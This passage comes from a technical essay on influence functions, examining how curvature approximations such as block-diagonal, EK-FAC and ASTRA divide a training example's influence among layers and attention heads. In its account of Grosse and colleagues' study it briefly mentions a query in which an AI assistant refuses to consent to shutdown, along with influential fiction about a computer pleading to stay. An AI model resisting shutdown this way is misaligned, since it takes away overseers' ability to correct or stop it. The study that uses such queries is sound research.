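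In the clothing test, this removed all variation in the selected prior precision, and the predicted probabilities agreed to about one part in a million. For weights, the method makes damped scores consistent, but not necessarily correct. A Surgeon score of 0.095 is still less than a fifth of the actual effect of removing the weight, because the method does not correct the quadratic model's incorrect prediction that $w_2$ can compensate. Pal and Rai say that they do not correct the behaviour of singular models with large amounts of data.

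The balance condition is also a choice. One option gives each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal length, and another sets the length of the incoming weights to 1. The two coincide in the product example only because the target is 1. With a target of 4 and a precision of 0.1, the first option gives both weights a Surgeon score of 0.40, while the second gives 0.78 and 0.85. Removing either weight actually increases the loss by 8. Pal and Rai choose between the options by marginal likelihood, which is a reasonable way to choose a prior but doesn't test whether the removal scores are accurate. Their method also requires units with the ReLU's scaling property and a network without normalisation layers, which rules out ordinary transformers. For the ResNets, they could apply it only to the last layer.

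For removal with the other weights frozen, one can avoid both the Gaussian and the scaling problem by working with products of weights. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, multiply the weights along every path from the start of the path to an output, and collect the products in a vector $\Phi(w)$. Rescaling a unit leaves each product unchanged. If no weight changes sign between two settings $w$ and $w'$, the outputs $f$ satisfy

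$$\lVert f_w(x)-f_{w'}(x)\rVert_1 \le \max(\lVert x\rVert_\infty, 1)\,\lVert\Phi(w)-\Phi(w')\rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in the input. Setting weights to zero meets the sign condition, and the last factor is then the sum of the absolute values of the path products that become zero. Gonon and colleagues show that two passes through the network are enough to compute this sum, without listing the paths.

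The two-weight network has a single path, and the product of its weights is 1 everywhere on the curve of minima. The bound limits the change in output from removing either weight to at most 1. The actual change is exactly 1, which gives the correct loss of 0.5. In larger networks, the bound can be much too high, because paths of opposite sign may cancel in the output while their absolute values still add up in the bound. The bound also does not depend on which units the training data activate. The theory covers convolutions, skip connections and batch normalisation, but not attention.

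## Dividing a training example's influence among layers and attention heads

The Gaussian used to estimate what a network would lose without some of its weights can also be used to trace the effect of one training example to particular parts of the network. Researchers have used this second kind of attribution to compare the layers involved in reciting a quotation with those involved in solving an arithmetic problem, and to find training texts that help an attention head form. The reliability of these results depends on the covariance matrix entries that link different layers, which most software sets to zero.

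### An exact sum over layers

Suppose that training example $m$ counts slightly more than before, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)$. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + r = 0$, where $r$ is the example's gradient at the trained weights. The weights therefore shift at the rate $-H^{-1}r$. Now let $f$ be some quantity of interest, such as the log probability of a certain answer to a certain question, and let $g$ be its gradient, the query gradient. By the chain rule, the example's influence on $f$ is

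$$\mathcal I = -\,g^\top H^{-1} r.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, the formula predicts the effect of training on one extra copy of the example. Since $H^{-1}$ is the covariance of the Laplace approximation, the formula equals the negative covariance, under that Gaussian, between linear approximations of $f$ and of the example's loss. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) keeps the covariance between $f$ and the loss but estimates it over the posterior near the trained weights, without inverting a Hessian.

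If $H$ is block-diagonal, with one block $H_\ell$ for each layer, its inverse is block-diagonal too, and the influence becomes

$$\mathcal I = -\sum_\ell g_\ell^\top H_\ell^{-1} r_\ell.$$

Each term in the block-diagonal approximation involves a single layer, so the total influence is exactly the sum of the layers' contributions. The term for layer $\ell$ is the influence the example would have if only that layer were trained on it and all the others stayed frozen.

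A full matrix gives a double sum instead:

$$\mathcal I = -\sum_k\sum_\ell g_k^\top\,\Sigma_{k\ell}\,r_\ell.$$

When $k$ and $\ell$ differ, the term describes an indirect effect in which the example pushes the weights of layer $\ell$, layer $k$ adjusts to the change, and that adjustment alters $f$. This term cannot be attributed to either layer alone. The terms with $k = \ell$ also differ from the block-diagonal ones, because $\Sigma_{\ell\ell}$ is the layer's marginal covariance while $H_\ell^{-1}$ is its conditional covariance.

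### Who gets the cross terms

Suppose weights 1 and 2 of the three-weight loss are two separate layers. The training example's gradient is 1 in layer 1 and 0 in layer 2, and the query gradient is 0 in layer 1 and 1 in layer 2. The two gradients are never nonzero in the same layer, so the block-diagonal influence is 0. With the full matrix, as before, weight 1 shifts by −5.26 and weight 2 by +4.74. Because $f$ increases with weight 2 at a rate of 1, the influence is 4.74, all of which comes from the cross term between the two layers.

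There are several reasonable ways to assign this 4.74, and two of them correspond to experiments:

- **Credit the layer that moves.** Layer $k$ receives $-g_k^\top(H^{-1}r)_k$. To first order, this is how much of the effect would disappear if someone trained on the extra example and then put layer $k$ back to its old weights.
- **Credit the layer that the example pushes.** Layer $\ell$ receives $-(H^{-1}g)_\ell^\top r_\ell$. This is how much would disappear if someone blocked the example's own gradient in layer $\ell$ but let that layer go on learning from all other examples.
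- **Split each cross term equally** between the two layers it joins.

The table applies these rules to the case above and to a second case, in which the example still pushes only layer 1 but $f$ depends equally on both layers.

| Rule | Query depends on layer 2 only: layer 1, layer 2 | Query depends on both: layer 1, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal matrix | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Full matrix, credit the layer that moves | 0, 4.74 | −5.26, 4.74 |
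| Full matrix, credit the layer that is pushed | 4.74, 0 | −0.53, 0 |
| Full matrix, split equally | 2.37, 2.37 | −2.89, 2.37 |

The three full-matrix rules always give the same total influence, 4.74 in the first case and −0.53 in the second, but they divide it completely differently. Another test would be to freeze a whole layer throughout training. In the first case, freezing either layer removes the entire effect, so the two reductions add up to 9.47, twice the total influence.

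Damping makes the problem less visible. In the first case, a damping of 0.1 lowers the full-matrix influence from 4.74 to 2.25, and a damping of 1 lowers it to 0.28. A heavily damped full matrix therefore gives nearly the same influence as a block-diagonal one, whatever couplings the data produce.

Leaving aside the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) gives the block that couples layers $i$ and $j$ as the average of $J_i^\top J_j$ over the training inputs, where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights of layer $i$. The block is large, and the coupling is strong, when both layers can change the outputs in the same way. This is plausible in a transformer, where every layer adds its result to a shared running total.

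The classical justification for ignoring such blocks comes solely from networks with one hidden layer, as *Better Hessians Matter* cautions. With squared error, the couplings between hidden units generally persist. With a cross-entropy loss, they contain the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a predicted probability. This factor approaches zero as the network grows confident, but language models are often far from certain about the next word. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the same factor also multiplies the diagonal entries, so confidence shrinks the couplings and the curvatures together. The correlations between weights depend on the ratio of the two and therefore need not fall.

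### Layerwise influence in large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended layerwise attribution to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They studied four pretrained transformers with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and $f$ was the log probability of the completion. The queries included simple facts, famous quotations, arithmetic problems, computer code, translations and role play, such as a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In most experiments, they searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

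These models had not reached a minimum of their training loss, so the derivation above does not strictly apply to them. Grosse and colleagues therefore use $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda$ the damping. They justify this with a modified objective from earlier work. This objective penalises changes to the network's current outputs on the training data, and adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ for moving away from the current weights $\theta^s$. The current weights minimise this objective exactly, even if training stopped early, and its Hessian there is $G+\lambda I$.

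"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" approximated the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ with EK-FAC, which has no entries between layers, so a training example's estimated influence is exactly the sum of the layers' contributions. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the paper averaged these contributions over the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 randomly chosen queries. Influence was spread almost evenly across the lower, middle and upper layers. This suggests that earlier studies missed much of the influence when they saved time by computing it for the last layer only, as many did.

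Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for queries involving memorised quotations and simple factual completions, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. For role play, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones. The smallest model showed roughly the same patterns, but less consistently.

Grosse and colleagues also took the 10,000 most influential sequences for a query and ranked them again using one third of the layers at a time. One query completed the sentence "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both contained the name of that index. The top sequence for the middle third discussed several other economic indicators, including the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, without naming the index. Sequences that ranked highest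 for the middle layers were generally related to the query by theme more than by shared words.

Model size affected which sequences were influential more than it affected which layers their influence came from. For the shutdown query, the 20 most influential sequences in the smallest model shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. In the largest model, the most influential sequence was a passage of fiction in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. In the smallest model, English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two queries, but their influence grew with model size.

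The same study divides influence among the tokens of a training sequence. This division works for any $H$, full or block-diagonal, because the sequence's gradient is already a sum over tokens. But Grosse and colleagues point out that a token's share is not the effect of deleting that token, since the gradient at each position also reflects the rest of the sequence.

### What the block-diagonal matrix decides in advance

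Influence divides exactly among layers because the matrix is block-diagonal, and it would do so for any network, however strongly its layers depend on one another. The matrix also affects which sequences are selected. A sequence whose influence comes only from cross terms between layers has a total influence of zero under a block-diagonal matrix, so it cannot appear among the top 500.

The finding that influence is even across layers needs care because a block-diagonal matrix can make concentrated influence look even. For example, a model might have eleven layers of one weight each, with one output equal to the sum of the first ten weights and another equal to the eleventh, each with squared-error loss. The training example's gradient and the query gradient are both 1 in every layer, and the damping is 0.1. With the block-diagonal matrix, every layer has an influence of 0.91, so the eleventh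 carries 9 per cent of the total. With the full matrix, the first ten layers share a single adjustment and carry 0.099 each, while the eleventh still carries 0.91, which is 48 per cent of the total under all three sharing rules. The block-diagonal matrix counts the shared adjustment ten times because it evaluates each layer as if only that layer could change. Nobody knows how redundant the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model are in this sense, so the example shows only that the reported evenness is compatible with quite uneven shares.

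Damping also affects comparisons between layers. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue, which amounts to giving each layer its own prior. One advantage is that a layer's share of the influence stays the same when someone rescales its weights and compensates elsewhere, which would not be true with one damping constant for the whole network. But the rule has a large effect in directions with little curvature. Suppose two layers have mean eigenvalues of 1 and 4, and in each layer both gradients equal 1 along a direction of zero curvature. The layers' contributions are then 10 and 2.5 in size, whereas a shared damping of 0.25 would make both 4, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

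The contrast between kinds of query is better supported. Every query for a given model uses the same matrix, so if influence falls in the upper layers for quotations and in the middle layers for arithmetic, the difference must come from the gradients, which are measured rather than assumed. The block-diagonal matrix could still distort the contrast if the missing cross terms are larger for one kind of query than for the other. The study's numerical validation tested total influence, not the shares of individual layers.

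To save memory, Grosse and colleagues split each layer's matrix into smaller blocks for the largest models, so these models differ from the smaller ones in their Gaussian approximation as well as their size. The increase in abstraction with model size is large enough that the different approximation seems unlikely to explain it, but small differences in layer profiles between model sizes deserve less confidence.

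### Attention held fixed

All these results leave out the attention heads. Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP weights and treated all other weights as fixed. They say they chose the MLPs because these contain most of a transformer's parameters and because earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but they acknowledge that the restriction probably misses some influence.

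The Gaussian assigns zero variance to the attention weights, so the calculation predicts what would happen if the model learned from an example through its MLPs alone. It cannot be used to compare MLPs with attention heads, and an even spread of influence across MLP layers does not show how much influence passes through attention.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) also treated layers as independent and considered only MLP weights, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. A document that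 influenced one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type, which Ruis and colleagues take as evidence that the models learn general procedures from documents.

The restriction to MLPs matters more for this conclusion than for factual recall. To calculate $(7-4)\times 7$ step by step, a model has to use attention to carry the intermediate result from one position in the text to another. If training on some documents mainly improved the attention heads' ability to do this, the analysis would underestimate those documents' influence. Ruis and colleagues also used different weights for different parts of the influence formula, which assumes the same weights throughout. They computed the curvature and the documents' gradients for the original pretrained models, but the query gradients for versions further trained to follow instructions.

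More recent work keeps the layer-by-layer matrix but divides influence among different parts. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) again use EK-FAC, but divide influence among learned features of images and text.

### Influence within a single head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) computes influence for the attention weights that the earlier studies held fixed. It examines two well-known kinds of attention head: previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

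Their method replaces $f$ with a probe, which is a number that measures how well a chosen head does its job. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention it pays to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, it is the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. The influence of a training example is then

$$\mathcal I_C = -\,g_C^\top\,\hat H_{CC}^{-1}\,r_C,$$

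where $C$ is the set of the head's weights, $g_C$ is the gradient of the probe and $\hat H_{CC}$ is an EK-FAC approximation to the curvature within the head.

Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix. (These queries have nothing to do with the prompts above.) The product of a query from one position and a key from another determines how strongly the first position attends to the second. With a separate block for each matrix, the approximation would set the coupling between them to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore stack the two into one matrix. Both receive the same inputs, so a single input matrix serves for both, and the matrix of output gradients becomes

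$$S = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbb E[d_Qd_Q^\top] & \mathbb E[d_Qd_K^\top]\\ \mathbb E[d_Kd_Q^\top] & \mathbb E[d_Kd_K^\top]\end{pmatrix},$$

where $d_Q$ and $d_K$ are the loss gradients at the outputs of the query and key matrices. The off-diagonal entries carry the coupling. They chose not to multiply the two matrices together because EK-FAC is derived for layers whose output is linear in their weights.

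In a network with output $w_1w_2$, putting the two weights in separate blocks can nearly double the influence computed with a joint block. Let $w_1$ be a query weight and $w_2$ a key weight, both equal to 1, with a damping of 0.1. Any quantity that depends only on the product has equal gradients for the two weights, so take both $g$ and $r$ to be $(1,1)$. The influence has a magnitude of 0.95 with a joint block and 1.82 with separate blocks. The separate-block figure is larger because it adds two results, each computed as if one weight made the whole adjustment by itself.

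The joint block may not remove this error entirely. A previous-token head multiplies the query at one position by the key at the previous position. If $d_Q$ and $d_K$ come from the same position, as the shared input suggests, the off-diagonal entries of $S$ capture the coupling only indirectly.

The head's other two matrices, value and output, determine what information it moves. Once the attention pattern is fixed, they too act only through their product, so separate blocks can double count them in the same way. Chen and colleagues nevertheless keep them separate and give an induction head the total

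$$\mathcal I_{QK} + \mathcal I_V + \mathcal I_O.$$

They call the remaining couplings negligible once the query-key coupling is included. They also object to merging the value and output matrices, because the value matrix acts on individual tokens while the output matrix acts on mixtures of them. This difference is a fair objection to multiplying the matrices and rules out stacking them, but it doesn't show that the coupling between them is small. If it isn't, the sum gives too much weight to what the head moves relative to where it attends.

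Restricting the calculation to one head also keeps the rest of the network fixed, because inverting the head's own block of the curvature matrix gives the covariance of its weights conditional on all the other weights. An unrestricted calculation would include the changes that training makes to earlier layers, which can alter the head's inputs. An induction head, for instance, depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues leave out such indirect effects because they expect summing influence along the whole path to add substantial noise. They describe their score as a first-order approximation for one mechanism, not a complete causal account.

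### Removing and repeating the selected data

Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining four small language models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample from the period in which the chosen head formed. For the induction head of the 14-million-parameter model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the 100,000 with the highest influence. They selected a similar proportion, roughly a tenth, for the other models. They then retrained each model, either ignoring the gradients of the selected samples or inserting extra copies of them.

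Ignoring the selected samples suppressed or delayed the induction head in all four models, and repeating them made it form sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The head still strengthened noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples in the period. Whether the researchers ignored or repeated the selected samples, the heads eventually reached similar strength, so the selected data changed the speed of learning more than its outcome.

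The selected samples, which included XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters, were full of repetition. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest model and generated synthetic data from those patterns. The table gives the induction head's score at the end of the test period. The score is the head's average attention to the correct earlier position in a repeated sequence.

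| Model | Synthetic samples added | Score with ordinary training | Score with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains range from about 10 to 16 per cent. Patterns taken from the 160-million-parameter model's own samples raised its score only to 0.521, less than patterns from the smallest model did. The data therefore seems to help because of its repetitive structure rather than anything specific to the curvature of a particular head.

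These interventions are stronger evidence than a plausible list of influential texts. The scores were calculated as if only one head could change, but the whole network trained freely in each intervention, so the conditional version is evidently good enough to find data that affects a head. Repetition does not fully explain the result, because control samples matched to the selected ones for repeated word sequences, entropy and subject area had a weaker effect. Samples selected with a probe that measured attention alone also had a weaker effect. These checks changed the probe or the data but kept the same curvature matrix, so they cannot show how much the joint query-key block contributed, or whether a much simpler matrix would have selected equally useful samples.

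The tests also give less support to dividing influence among individual heads. Chen and colleagues took the samples selected for one induction head in the smallest model and scored them on every other head. The highest scores all belonged to induction heads, and most other heads scored about ten times lower. Adding or removing the samples also changed the other induction heads. So the method distinguishes one type of head from other types, but it doesn't isolate the data that influenced one particular head.

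In the largest of the four models, which has 160 million parameters, heads appeared to compensate for one another. The same interventions weakened some heads' induction scores considerably, one of them by 0.26, while strengthening others. In the 14-million-parameter model, they changed scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. Chen and colleagues present the compensation as a preliminary observation, and over a long stretch of training it may involve more than a Gaussian could describe. But cross terms represent how one head adjusts to a change in another, and an approximation with a separate matrix for each head has no cross terms. An example with a positive score for a head could therefore end up weakening that head once the others have adjusted.

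## Testing curvature approximations by retraining

Chen and colleagues checked their influence scores by retraining, but they used the same curvature matrix throughout. To find out how much the matrix matters, researchers score the same examples with several matrices and see which scores best predict the effect of retraining on altered data. More accurate matrices usually give better predictions. But these tests only check an example's total influence, which can be right even when it is divided wrongly among layers or heads.

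### How the test works

The most direct test would remove one example and retrain, but the effect of a single example easily disappears among the differences between training runs with different random seeds. Researchers therefore change much more of the data at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, typically 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Retrain the network from scratch on each subset with several random seeds, and average the resulting values of the quantity of interest $f$.
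3. Predict each subset's value by adding up the influences of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual value, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The linear datamodeling score is this rank correlation, usually averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. With four subsets, swapping the top two lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

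The score uses only ranks, so it doesn't test the size of the predicted effects. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and learns the mean of 100 numbers $x_i$ that average zero, using the loss $\sum_i\tfrac12(w-x_i)^2$. Each number has an influence of $x_i/100$ on $w$, so the predicted $w$ for a subset of 50 is the subset's sum divided by 100. Retraining on the subset gives its sum divided by 50. The prediction is half the true value for every subset, yet the score is a perfect 1. The prediction is too small because removing half the data halves the posterior precision, while the influence formula keeps the covariance for the full dataset.

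### A correct total with the wrong parts

The three ways of sharing cross terms among layers divide each example's total influence differently, but the total is the same, so they get the same score.

A wrong matrix can also pass the test. In the eleven-layer example, ten layers share one adjustment and the eleventh has its own. If the training examples differ only in the size of their gradients, the block-diagonal matrix makes every total about 5.3 times as large as the full matrix does. Both matrices therefore rank all subsets identically and get the same score, even though the eleventh layer's share is 9 per cent under the block-diagonal matrix and 48 per cent under the full matrix.

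Retraining could in principle test the shares as well. One could continue training from the same weights on altered data, restore one layer's old weights, and measure how much of the effect disappears. The usual protocol doesn't allow this because it starts each run from new random weights. Hidden units and attention heads can then differ in order and role between runs, so a layer from one network generally won't work in another.

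### Adding one approximation at a time

*Better Hessians Matter* compares the matrices step by step. The networks were small multilayer perceptrons with tanh units, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They had one, four or eight layers and between 16 and 128 units per layer. Each configuration required about 5,000 retrained networks (100 subsets with 50 seeds each). With networks this small, the researchers could start from the exact Hessian and simplify it in four steps:

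1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix.
2. Set all entries between layers to zero.
3. Replace each layer's block with its EK-FAC approximation.
4. Replace the EK-FAC eigenvalues with those of plain K-FAC.

They used no damping because it would have affected the matrices differently. Instead, when inverting a matrix, they ignored directions with curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value. This is equivalent to giving those directions zero variance, whereas a damped Gaussian gives them its largest variances. The rule also keeps strongly negative curvatures, which no Gaussian can have.

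The linear datamodeling score generally fell with each further approximation. The Hessian scored about the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix or higher, followed in descending order by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Deeper networks had lower scores with every matrix and larger gaps between matrices. The gaps had narrowed by 1,000 epochs.

The table shows the percentage of the total drop in score, from the Hessian to K-FAC, that occurs at each of the four steps. The total drop differs from row to row. A negative entry means that the score rose at that step.

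| Network and training | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | To block-diagonal | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 16 units, 10 epochs | 72 | 13 | −2 | 18 |
| 8 layers, 16 units, 100 epochs | 19 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| 8 layers, 16 units, 1,000 epochs | 5 | 47 | 9 | 39 |
| 4 layers, 16 units, 100 epochs | 40 | 25 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 layer, 16 units, 100 epochs | 12 | 9 | 34 | 46 |
| 1 layer, 32 units, 100 epochs | 12 | 47 | 10 | 31 |
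| 1 layer, 64 units, 100 epochs | 19 | 25 | 21 | 35 |
| 1 layer, 128 units, 100 epochs | 14 | 43 | 10 | 32 |

The abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of the matrix error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's incorrect eigenvalues. This is roughly right for the matrix error, which the researchers measured by applying the approximate inverse and then the true Hessian to training gradients and comparing the result with the original gradients. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 35 to 70 per cent of this error and is the largest step in six of the eight rows. But it accounts for at most 46 per cent of the drop in score and is the largest step in only two rows. Removing the entries between layers lowers the score most in three rows.

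A small matrix error can also lower the score a lot. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 3.5 per cent of the matrix error but 72 per cent of the drop in score. The part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits was still large then, and it shrank as training continued.

The individual percentages are probably imprecise. In networks with one layer, going from 16 to 32 units raised the share of the block-diagonal step from 9 to 47 per cent, which is hard to explain by width alone. The trend with depth is better supported, because a separate measurement found that the proportion of the Gauss-Newton matrix lying between layers rose strongly as networks got deeper. This trend is a reason for caution about layerwise attribution in large transformers, although the experiments did not include any.

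### ReLU networks agree within layers only

In networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits affects only the entries that couple different layers, as *Better Hessians Matter* also points out. For example, the only nonzero second derivative of the output $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ is the mixed one, with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$.

Each layer's conditional covariance is thus the same under the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, and so is any attribution from a block-diagonal approximation. Marginal variances can differ, and correlations between layers can even have opposite signs. For example, if the product $ab$ of two weights is fitted to a target of 1.5 with squared error and a weight decay precision of 1, training settles at $a=b=0.71$ with a residual of 1. Both matrices have diagonal entries of 1.5, but the off-diagonal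 entry is −0.5 in the Hessian and 0.5 in the Gauss-Newton matrix. The correlation between the two weights is therefore +0.33 under the Hessian and −0.33 under the Gauss-Newton matrix.

This is an extreme case because the residual is so large, and the disagreement vanishes as the residuals approach zero. But it means that a full Gauss-Newton matrix can have entries for the correlations between layers and still get them wrong. In a ReLU network, the first two simplification steps change only the curvature between layers, so any accuracy lost in those steps comes from that change. The experiments don't test this prediction because they used tanh units, for which the omitted part also affects weights within a layer.

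### Restoring the missing terms by iteration

Calculating influence requires only the vector $v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, $\lambda$ the damping and $g$ the query gradient. The influence of a training example with gradient $r$ is then $-v^\top r$. For a large network, the full curvature matrix is too big to store, but one can multiply $G$ by a vector without storing $G$. One can therefore start with a guess for $v$, check how far $(G+\lambda I)v$ is from $g$, and correct the guess repeatedly.

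The plain version of this procedure can take thousands of steps, because it converges slowly in directions with little curvature. Stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. On the three-weight loss with a step size of 0.5, the estimated marginal variance of weight 1 is 2.27 after 10 steps and 5.23 after 100, compared with the true value of 5.26.

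Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, speed this up with a method called ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and also uses EK-FAC to scale each correction:

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)v - g\big].$$

Here $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix. The term in square brackets is zero only when $v$ is the exact solution for the full damped Gauss-Newton matrix, so the result can include couplings between layers even though $P$ has none.

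The three-weight loss illustrates this. Suppose weights 1 and 2 are in separate layers and the query gradient is 1 for weight 1 and 0 for weight 2. With no damping and a step size of 1, the block-diagonal answer for the two weights is $(1, 0)$. The first correction changes it to $(1, -0.9)$ and the second to $(1.81, -0.9)$. After about 50 corrections, it is within 1 per cent of the full answer, $(5.26, -4.74)$.

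Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA with perceptrons on two regression and two image datasets, a convolutional ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2. It needed 200 or 300 corrections and improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its linear datamodeling score was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influences from several training runs often raised it to 0.6. On the ResNet-9, ASTRA reached 0.6 with averaging, while influence functions with EK-FAC had reached 0.25.

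The improvement may come from restoring couplings between layers, from correcting EK-FAC's errors within each layer, or both, and no experiment separated the two corrections. The errors within layers are especially serious in convolutions, where EK-FAC makes further assumptions about how gradients vary across an image. For GPT-2, the calculation covered only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, so ASTRA could restore couplings between those weights but not those involving attention heads. ASTRA also still uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, so any errors in that matrix's couplings remain.

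In another experiment, Wang and colleagues first calculated influence using only directions with curvature above 0.1, then added directions with progressively lower curvature, down to 0.00001. The scores rose substantially as they added these directions. Accurate attribution therefore depends on the part of the Gaussian that damping and low-rank approximations change most. The cut-off of 0.0001 in *Better Hessians Matter* may have lowered the scores of all its matrices for the same reason.

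An ASTRA result can also be split by layer, since $v^\top r$ is a sum over weights. Wang and colleagues apply the inverse curvature to the query gradient, which credits the layers where the training example has a gradient. Applying it to the example's gradient would credit the layers whose weights change. Both splits have the same total, so the improved retraining scores aren't evidence for either one.

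### A response near the trained weights

Even an exact calculation would not match retraining from scratch. Wang and colleagues report a 2022 finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that influence functions for neural networks approximate a response near the trained weights better than full retraining. This response minimises the modified objective that Grosse and colleagues used for language models, which penalises changes to the weights and outputs. The formula assumes that the altered training starts from the final weights and that the original training reached a minimum. These two assumptions account for much of the difference from full retraining.

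Suppose the target for the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ rises from 1 to 1.1. The solution nearest $(1,1)$ increases each weight by about 0.05. Retraining from another starting point might end at $(2, 0.55)$, which gives the same output but changes the two weights very differently. An influence function can therefore predict the output after retraining much better than it predicts the individual weights.

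Averaging influences over several training runs reduces the error from the assumed starting point, and it helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. But averaging helps only with total influences, because a particular head in one run may have no counterpart in another.

### Finding data that is known to matter

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that teach a language model a particular skill. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the data answered correctly and the other did not, so they could be reasonably confident that the removed sentences mattered for those questions.

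The controls worked better for grammar than for facts. With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy on words that usually need a negation, such as "anymore", from 86 to 54 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. For facts, accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points, and only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in another passed the test.

The study compared three matrices:

- **GradSim** uses the identity matrix, so it compares gradients without any curvature.
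- **TrackStar** uses products of gradients from both the training data and the test questions, in separate blocks.
- **K-FAC** uses the Kronecker-factored approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix.

For each test question, the researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on the wrong one. They measured what share of the top ten contained the construction or fact being tested. With the best method for each construction, this share ranged from 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns to 86 per cent for quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars". For facts, it was at most 35 per cent. A simple keyword search found the right sentences for reflexive pronouns every time.

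GradSim was consistently the weakest, so using some curvature helped. K-FAC was best for all four grammatical constructions, but TrackStar was best for facts. TrackStar's advantage may have little to do with the posterior, because its matrix includes gradients from the test questions, which a posterior given the training data would not. The matrix reduces the weight of directions that dominate those gradients, which probably reduces the effect of wording that the factual questions share.

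EK-FAC did not clearly improve on K-FAC, although it did fairly consistently in *Better Hessians Matter*. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. Changing how gradients were compressed to save memory affected the scores much more, with correlations as low as 0.20 between scores based on the same kind of matrix.

Differences in design could explain why eigenvalues mattered in one study and not in the other. Sindlinger and colleagues used damping, which reduces the effect of errors in small eigenvalues, and divided each gradient by its length, which removes some differences in scale. They also counted how many of the top ten sentences had a chosen property, instead of predicting the results of retraining on random subsets. A sentence without the property counts as a miss even if the model learned from it. "The boy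 hurt his knee", for example, contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model learn to use "himself". A more accurate matrix could rank such sentences higher and score worse.

Neither study refutes the other. The 2026 study did not include a full matrix or an exact block-diagonal one, so it cannot show whether couplings between layers matter in language models. It also used only one random seed.

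### When influences do not add up

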